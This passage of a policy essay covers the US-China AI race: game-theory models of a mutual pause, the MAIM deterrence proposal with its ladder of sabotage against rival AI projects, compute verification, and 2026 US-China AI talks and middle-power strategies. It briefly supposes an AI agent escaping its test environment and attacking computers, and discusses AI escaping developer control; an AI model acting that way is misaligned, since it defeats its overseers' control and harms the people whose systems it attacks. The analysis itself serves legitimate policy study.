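Lower stakes make restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can keep a mutual pause even when the loss from a catastrophe is only 0.8. Promises to share the benefits of AI, which both Aschenbrenner and Amodei have proposed, could lower the stakes if rivals believed them. Making the outcome less predictable also helps. With σ at 0.2, a lead of 0.1 and a loss of 2, both countries pause. If the loss is more than about 4.2, a mutual pause can hold at any lead, even with σ at 0.1 and winner-takes-all stakes.

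### Objections to the models

The result depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure from expert surveys, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5% and estimates for a wider range of disasters are higher. If racing carries a 5% risk, a cost of 2 is no longer enough for equal rivals to keep a mutual pause, and they need a cost of 2.9.

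Even that understates the problem, because in this model a racer that takes less risk also gains less speed. If racing brought the full speed boost at a 5% risk, the cost would have to reach 6.8, or 38 at a 1% risk. The usual reply is that extinction would be far more than 38 times as bad as losing a contest with China. People who believe this have good reason to want a mutual pause even at low risk, unlike those who think defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction.

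The model also assumes, optimistically, that if both countries pause, all the danger disappears and one of them then wins safely. Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, or whether it can be done. The LessWrong post doesn't rely on this assumption. In its version, a mutual pause means that nobody builds anything, and the result is still a trust game when doom is bad enough.

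States are not single actors, either. An American president serves a four-year term and may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a more personal motive, that superintelligence might arrive soon enough to let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers do not think this way, though company heads might. The objection is serious because a race could defeat a country's purposes while serving those of the people who run it.

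Roussel and colleagues' game is also played only once, while a real pause would have to last for years. They expect countries to keep pausing until a little more safety is worth less to them than the chance to jump ahead. A pause could therefore end before anyone had solved the problem that prompted it. The number of competitors could also grow. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of these projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but better algorithms may eventually let many more developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

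Other models predict worse outcomes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated rounds, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make this worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. The models disagree less than their titles suggest, because in nearly all of them cooperation depends on how much the players fear catastrophe.

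Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, rejects the premise that faster development is more dangerous. She argues in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues grant that AGI might help governments monitor agreements and avoid misjudging each other. But these benefits would come only after the race, and only if people still controlled the AI.

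Finally, a country has to be able to tell whether its rival has paused. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is doubtful now that companies train frontier models to sell to ordinary customers.

### The argument over a moratorium

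Campaigners have been asking for a halt since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to go six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it.

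On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated AI slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Two years earlier, Amodei had urged democracies to build AI quickly.

Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had made the same complaint about the 2025 statement. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against the coordinated slowdown that Amodei asked for. In Roussel and colleagues'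 model, equal rivals would not stop alone unless the harm from a catastrophe were nearly nine times the value of the prize.

Trump's own reason is harder to counter, because a leader who thinks catastrophe won't happen will race in almost any of these models. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and worried voters do not decide whether to pause. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges that major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident.

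Distrust is also a problem on the Chinese side. Experts quoted by Qi, who writes for the state-run Global Times, said that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are trying to contain China. Amodei's past support for chip controls makes this suspicion easy to understand. But the suspicion is dangerous in a trust game, because a country that sees an offer of restraint as a trick will keep racing.

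Sharing safety research requires much less trust. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing that. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI is a harder case because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful to a rival's army.

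## The case for deterrence and agreement between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union competed throughout the Cold War, but they learned to make the competition less dangerous. Each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which gave both a reason not to strike first. They also installed a hotline, signed arms treaties and let inspectors count each other's missiles. Some people propose a similar arrangement for AI because they doubt that the United States and China will stop competing. They want to use threats, agreements or both to discourage reckless attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

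### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a name modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

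A country close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They have reason to stop the project either way, and a promise to use the technology peacefully won't reassure them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a government expecting this would be less likely to start. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

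- Spies find out what the project depends on.
- Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the model or its training data so that it performs badly.
- Hackers openly attack cooling systems or power stations.
- Armed forces strike the data centres.
- The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM is partly a prediction that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects anyway, and partly advice on how to keep those threats from causing a war. The advice is that governments should explain in advance how they would escalate, build the largest data centres far from cities, and eventually let rivals inspect them.

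This advice is most demanding for the country in the lead. American companies are ahead, so an American project would probably be the first target of sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, nevertheless advises against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. Aschenbrenner wanted nearly the opposite, with laboratories guarded like military secrets. A government would also find it hard to protect a laboratory from theft while leaving it vulnerable to sabotage.

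### Seeing a bid in time

Rivals cannot deter a bid for superintelligence that they fail to notice. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not a change in software, which may be the decisive step in an AI project. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot see each other's progress well enough, and that a sudden jump in ability could catch them off guard. A government with poor information might miss a real bid or attack a harmless project.

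Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race, since governments would be just as nervous and ill-informed without MAIM. That is fair, but poor visibility remains a problem for anyone relying on deterrence. They also point out that frontier data centres are hard to hide, but finding one does not reveal whether the models inside it are designing their successors.

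Deterrence also depends on how quickly AI could advance. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. An intelligence agency that learned of the process after one month would have time to act if it took six months, but would be too late if it took two weeks. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has yet observed such a process.

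### Whether sabotage would work

Frontier AI projects are currently easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Burying a large data centre would protect it from missiles, but this would take years and the centre would still depend on outside power.

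MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop progress, partly because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places and move the work to other data centres. Its researchers would also still know which methods had worked. Sabotage might therefore delay a rich project by a few months, which matters a great deal in a close race but much less if the project is years ahead.

Even reliable sabotage might fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well continue the programme.

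Suppose a country values superintelligence at 10, loses 1 by trying to build it, and gets 0 if it stops. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the attempt has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the country goes ahead. Sabotage alone deters the country only if it works more than 90% of the time. If a failed attempt also brings a punishment that sets the country back 5, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets, sabotage that works more than 60% of the time is enough. A saboteur can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening a harsher punishment, but a harsher threat also makes a wider war more likely.

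Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a country determined to race, because the country would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. Their advice to threaten only the most dangerous work, especially fully automated AI research, is a better answer. A country that complied could keep developing AI under human supervision. If that were worth 2 in the example, and sabotage would destroy it too, sabotage would need a success rate above 70%, rather than 90%, to deter the country.

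### Limiting escalation

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government acting on bad intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a known series of steps makes this less likely, because a country that suffers a minor cyberattack can recognise it as a warning rather than the start of a war. They add that without sabotage as an option, a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to being left behind.

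The warning works only if the victim understands it. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a developer whose model performs badly may blame a bug. Hackers also have trouble showing in advance what they can do, because a rival who learns of a weakness can fix it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that it needs neither, because the saboteur stops a project in advance and doesn't have to punish anyone afterwards. Their response defends MAIM well as a deterrent but deals poorly with escalation, because the victim will still want to know who attacked it and may retaliate against the wrong country.

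Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That confrontation grew into a war in 2026 even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of attempts to dominate the world with superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change, as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, a country that bombed a company's data centre would find it very hard to persuade others that it had acted in self-defence.

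### Drawing a red line

A red line is an action that a state has said it will not tolerate. MIRI accepts MAIM's account of the strategic problem but considers its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as a red line, by which they mean fully autonomous AI research and development. They exclude research in which AI only assists people.

A laboratory could cross that line gradually. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from about a quarter to 90%, and a few people approved work they barely had time to read, people would still officially supervise the research. A foreign government would have to decide whether this was recursion without being able to observe the work.

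Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a vague threat is much easier to interpret when the forbidden act has obvious effects, such as a city losing its electricity.

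They also answer that governments should keep talking about which developments they would not accept, and support the talks with inspections. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can move to a more dependable, verified arrangement. Deterrence would then be a step towards agreement, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it.

### What an agreement could verify

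Verification means showing one country that another is following agreed rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, explains that countries may refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. An ideal scheme would let each side check the other's compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

The group's main study of the problem is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics to avoid overstating their conclusions, and they still found workable ways to verify some agreements.

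Large data centres and the chips in them are the most promising place to start because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, they are physical. A country could declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would compare these figures with sales records and electricity use, and chips could confirm their own location. The inspectors would then check what a random sample of chips had been used for.

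This needs fewer checks than one might expect. If a fraction *f* of the chips are doing forbidden work and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a site's chips have been used to break the rules, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell how each chip has been used, and it doesn't cover data centres the country never declared.

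Checking what a chip has been doing is difficult because an inspector who can read a company's code can also steal it. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore suggests having an AI system inspect data centres, since it could examine the confidential records and report only whether someone had broken a rule. Each government would need to trust this system, but would probably suspect the other of tampering with it. Engineers still have to build and test much of the equipment for such checks. Harack and colleagues argue that starting the research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

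Inspectors have no comparable way to count algorithms. A researcher can memorize a better training method and use it in another country without leaving any physical trace. Better algorithms also weaken limits on compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner assumed, developers who kept to an agreed limit for two years could by then train a model that would have needed ten times that limit at the start. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to negotiate lower limits regularly.

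The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods in detail as a guide for AI. The comparison has limits, because reactor fuel usually needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, while the same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking model the next.

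Weapons would be even harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Armies are unlikely to let rivals read that software.

### The talks under Biden

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on the risks of AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

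In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries. The promise was easy to make because the United States had already adopted the policy for itself in 2022, and no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. It did not cover AI that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, even though a president with a few minutes to decide might depend on such AI almost completely.

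### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes agreements on trade, Iran and North Korea but does not mention AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed during the visit to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

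The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue held under that arrangement, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles the tariff talks, became the main American voice on them. Trade negotiators meet often, so AI gets regular attention, but either side could treat safety as something to bargain over along with tariffs.

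Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced further dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

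Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi spoke only of guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control.

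The American and Chinese accounts of the last two meetings differ as follows:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Washington: the next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Washington: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen: human control | Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy for major military actions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

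The Washington texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's official text kept "AI". In the longer Chinese-language report on Shenzhen, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump names "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation, but Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. This difference probably matters little as long as both sides mean the same technology.

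The difference over Shenzhen matters more. Keeping AI under human control could mean preventing it from escaping its developers, which would still allow an army to use autonomous drones. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. But both governments published the nuclear understanding in 2024, so China's silence about military decisions this time is a reason for caution.

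### What the two governments have promised

Nothing the two governments have published on AI is legally binding. They have signed no AI treaty and agreed to no penalties, inspections or numerical limits. They can be more specific on other subjects. The White House account of the May summit listed 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases.

Bessent's account of the military understanding leaves its scope uncertain. He said at one point that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but at another he mentioned only "major" operations. He did not define "major" or "involved". "Involved" could describe a general who approves a list of 500 targets in the morning, or an operator who has ten seconds to cancel each strike. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has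 explained how the understanding will work. The understanding also concerns the kind of weapon that inspectors would find hardest to check.

The incident channel is more practical. Bessent wants it to carry prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. If an American AI agent escaped its test environment and began attacking Chinese computers, for example, Washington could warn Beijing that this was an accident. But the channel is undefined too. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what notice each side would have to give the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

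Such a warning helps only if the other side receives and believes it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Any new channel could fail in the same way during a crisis, which is when the two governments would need it most.

So far, these talks have not followed the path Hendrycks and Khoja expected. The talks came out of trade negotiations, and neither government has publicly threatened sabotage to bring them about. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, because the two sides have not yet agreed to anything demanding enough to need enforcement. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models would be a much better test.

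It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the round was still pending. No one seems to have publicly announced it by early December, though officials could have met quietly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce.

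## The choices open to middle powers

The United States and China have held their AI talks without other countries, though a war or an accident with advanced AI would harm those countries too. Most of them also depend on the two leaders for the technology. In 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended Mythos and a related model, Fable, for everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Washington later lifted the order, but foreign governments had learned how quickly they could lose access.

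Middle powers cannot easily replace foreign AI with their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, while most national AI projects elsewhere cost a few billion.

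### The layers of sovereign AI

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with their own computing capacity, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Because no middle power controls everything it needs, Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree that varies from one layer of the technology to the next.

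| Layer | What a middle power can own | What it usually buys or rents | How it can lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Companies that handle one step of production | Nvidia processors | Washington refuses an export licence |
| Data centres | Land, power supply, buildings and the machines inside | American cloud services | The cloud company closes the account |
| Models | Its own smaller models and copies of open-weight ones | Closed frontier models, over the internet | The developer or its government blocks foreign users |
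| Data | Health records, factory data, texts in local languages | Foreign storage | Only one supplier's software can read the files |
| Applications | Software for its hospitals, courts and factories | Foreign office software and AI agents | The model underneath changes or disappears |
| Rules | Its own laws and purchasing conditions | Technical standards from abroad | Foreign companies withhold products, or their governments threaten tariffs |

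Having its own chips and copies of models mainly gives a country more time if foreign suppliers cut it off. Chips that it already has will keep working for years after an export ban, whereas a provider can withdraw a rented model within hours. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a country has downloaded, though the developer may stop publishing new ones.

Strength in one layer does not give a country control of the others. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Japanese manufacturers have decades of production data that foreign rivals would struggle to match. But Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves its hardware exposed to American law. Many other projects also rely on Nvidia. Joshi cites the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which found that Nvidia supplied the processors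 for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects the center tracked worldwide.

Rules are the cheapest layer of AI for a middle power to control. European law has changed how American companies behave because they value access to the European market. But Brookings dismisses regulation without home-grown technology as "dependence management". For example, banning hospitals from using an unsafe model does not provide them with a safe one.

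Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: aligning with a superpower, sharing the work with other countries, specialising in something everyone needs, or hedging with a mix of suppliers. The United Arab Emirates is a good example of aligning, the European Union of sharing, the Netherlands of specialising and Singapore of hedging.

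### Aligning with the United States

A country that commits to one superpower can get the best technology quickly, without paying to invent it. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Nvidia and other partners.

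Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The Times of Israel quotes an estimate that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 68 megawatts, a third of the 200 megawatts in Stargate UAE's first phase. The whole campus would take roughly 2.5 million chips.

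Washington relaxed its controls on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets these terms:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can import advanced AI chips without a licence. State-owned companies do not qualify automatically.
- G42 and a related company, Core42, can do the same, but they have to become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep this status.
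- Approved American companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE need no licence either. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names Amazon, Apple and xAI among them.
- Everyone else in the country still needs a licence.

The second condition is a major concession for a country that wants sovereign AI, because its leading AI company would come under American law. G42 has been considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

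Alignment has also made the UAE a target. After Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target, the Emiratis began replacing it with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Electricity is another burden, since at full capacity the data centres could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

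The terms of the Gulf chip deals could still get worse. Critics fear that China will rent access to chips in the Emirates that it cannot buy itself (Mattone 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). In November 2026 senior members of Congress pushed to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. But Hancock quotes an analyst who considers the deals fairly secure because they rest on agreements between governments.

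Few countries could copy the UAE. American officials cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States among their reasons for the July rule. A country with less money, or less military value to Washington, should expect worse terms.

### Building regional capacity

The European Union wants to pool its members' money to build "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, invited bids to build up to seven of them, at a total cost of about €30 billion. According to Brookings, they are part of InvestAI, a European effort begun in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion.

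Up to €10 billion of the €30 billion would be public money, about half of it from the EU. The Commission hopes private investors will supply the rest. It has described a gigafactory as holding around 100,000 advanced chips, so seven would hold about 700,000. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 chips from Nvidia, but the project the two companies announced in October 2026 involves only about 27,000.

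At best, European companies and ministries would get computing power governed by European law, and no member state would face an American or Chinese threat alone. Europe would still buy most of its chips from Nvidia, but a bloc of 27 countries can bargain harder than a single country.

Europe's main problems are size and speed. €30 billion is about a twentieth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone, and the first gigafactories will not open until around the middle of 2028. Member states also compete over who will host the centres and whose companies will get the work.

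Brookings thinks public purchasing is a stronger tool for Europe. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so directing 1% of that to European AI would give suppliers €20 billion in annual sales. Suppliers could borrow against those contracts, and the hospitals and railways using their products would produce data for improving them. World trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, though there are exceptions for security. Buyers would also have to accept products that may at first be worse than American ones.

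### Holding a chokepoint

A country can also make itself hard to cut off by supplying something the leaders need. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far ahead the best models are of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the motive and the means to ration its best models. A country with a vital place in the supply chain would have the best chance of keeping access. They consider such a position useful in almost every other scenario too.

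The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet chip-printing machines. ASML reported sales of €28.3 billion in its 2024 annual report. South Korea has a similar strength in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung accounted for roughly four-fifths of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research company Counterpoint.

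These positions are harder to use than they look. So far, Washington has made more use of ASML's position than the Dutch government has. ASML's machines contain American technology, including a light source from its San Diego subsidiary, and Washington claims authority over some foreign equipment made with such technology. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. More than a third of ASML's 2024 sales were to China, so further restrictions could be expensive.

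Forethought, a research group, suggests a bargain in which countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States beat China in return for lasting access to frontier AI. The group admits it is hard to say what Britain could do if Washington broke the deal. A Dutch or Korean government could at least delay spare parts or memory chips, but that would hurt its own exporters and risk its supply of American processors. Brookings advises against making such threats at all. America's dependence on foreign suppliers may restrain Washington anyway, since American officials know which ones they cannot replace.

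A country without a chokepoint will find it hard to create one, because nobody knows what AI developers will need most in the 2030s. It may also let a valuable company be sold abroad before recognising its worth. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, for more than $500 million. Many in Britain welcomed the sale at the time, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss.

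### Using Chinese models without choosing China

Singapore has a cheaper way to keep its options open. AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages as part of a S$70 million national effort. In August 2025 it released a version built on Google's open-weight model Gemma, and three months later one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

AI Singapore trained the Qwen version on more than 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from regional languages such as Burmese, Malay and Thai. This added less than 0.3% to the about 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had used to train the original. The model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a user's questions need never leave the country. Singapore has meanwhile joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on.

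This strategy has drawbacks. Chinese models may avoid or slant subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, and further training may not remove all of this bias. Singapore also depends on Alibaba and Google to keep publishing good models. Chatham House adds that mixing American, Chinese and European products takes skilled engineers and can make all the suppliers suspicious. It thinks hedging suits countries like Singapore and Japan, which can manage the extra work.

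Washington may also make hedging harder. By August 2026 China's World AI Cooperation Organization had grown to 38 members (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Kazakhstan belongs to it and has also signed the Pax Silica declaration. That month Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American-backed text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The draft warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington enforced such a rule, Kazakhstan would have to choose between Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. Singapore might not, because it can download Chinese models without joining the organisation.

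### Sharing compute and models

Some people want middle powers to combine their strengths. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that these countries should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the superpowers and the giant cloud companies. Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) found that his warning had become more urgent by June, as governments sought access to Mythos to protect themselves from cyberattacks.

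The most ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends that "bridge powers" pool their computing power and specialist data, and place a few large bets on research that does not depend on matching American spending. It also argues that there is a market for unusually reliable AI in industries that will not use a system they cannot control.

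In an interview that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier AI. He fears that countries without it will keep falling further behind and lose the power to refuse a superpower's demands. In *The Moonshot* he calls any lesser attempt at independence "sovereignty theatre". His estimate works out at $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026. Leicht concedes that companies much closer to the frontier are struggling, and that Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. A coalition could therefore spend $500 billion and still finish well behind.

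Leicht took a different view in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which he wrote with Dean Ball. They argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. That is a much cheaper goal, but it assumes the leaders will keep selling them the technology.

Brookings recommends a middle course in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool their efforts on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the software. They would have to avoid competing with China on price, because China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even this plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than European and national funds can now provide.

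Europe has both a good and a bad precedent. Airbus became a serious rival to Boeing because it had capital, clear responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European network for cloud services and data, had a standards association and many pilot projects but never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

The joint projects that exist are much smaller than these plans:

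- Institutions and companies in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Norway and Australia have contributed computing power to make Apertus, an open Swiss model, freely available. Taylor and Tan (2025), in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, want much more cooperation of this kind.
- The Canadian developer Cohere made a deal with Aleph Alpha of Germany in April 2026, which Goldman (2026) presents in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* as part of a search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology.
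- The UAE agreed in February 2026 to pay for a supercomputer in India that will use American chips under Indian data rules.

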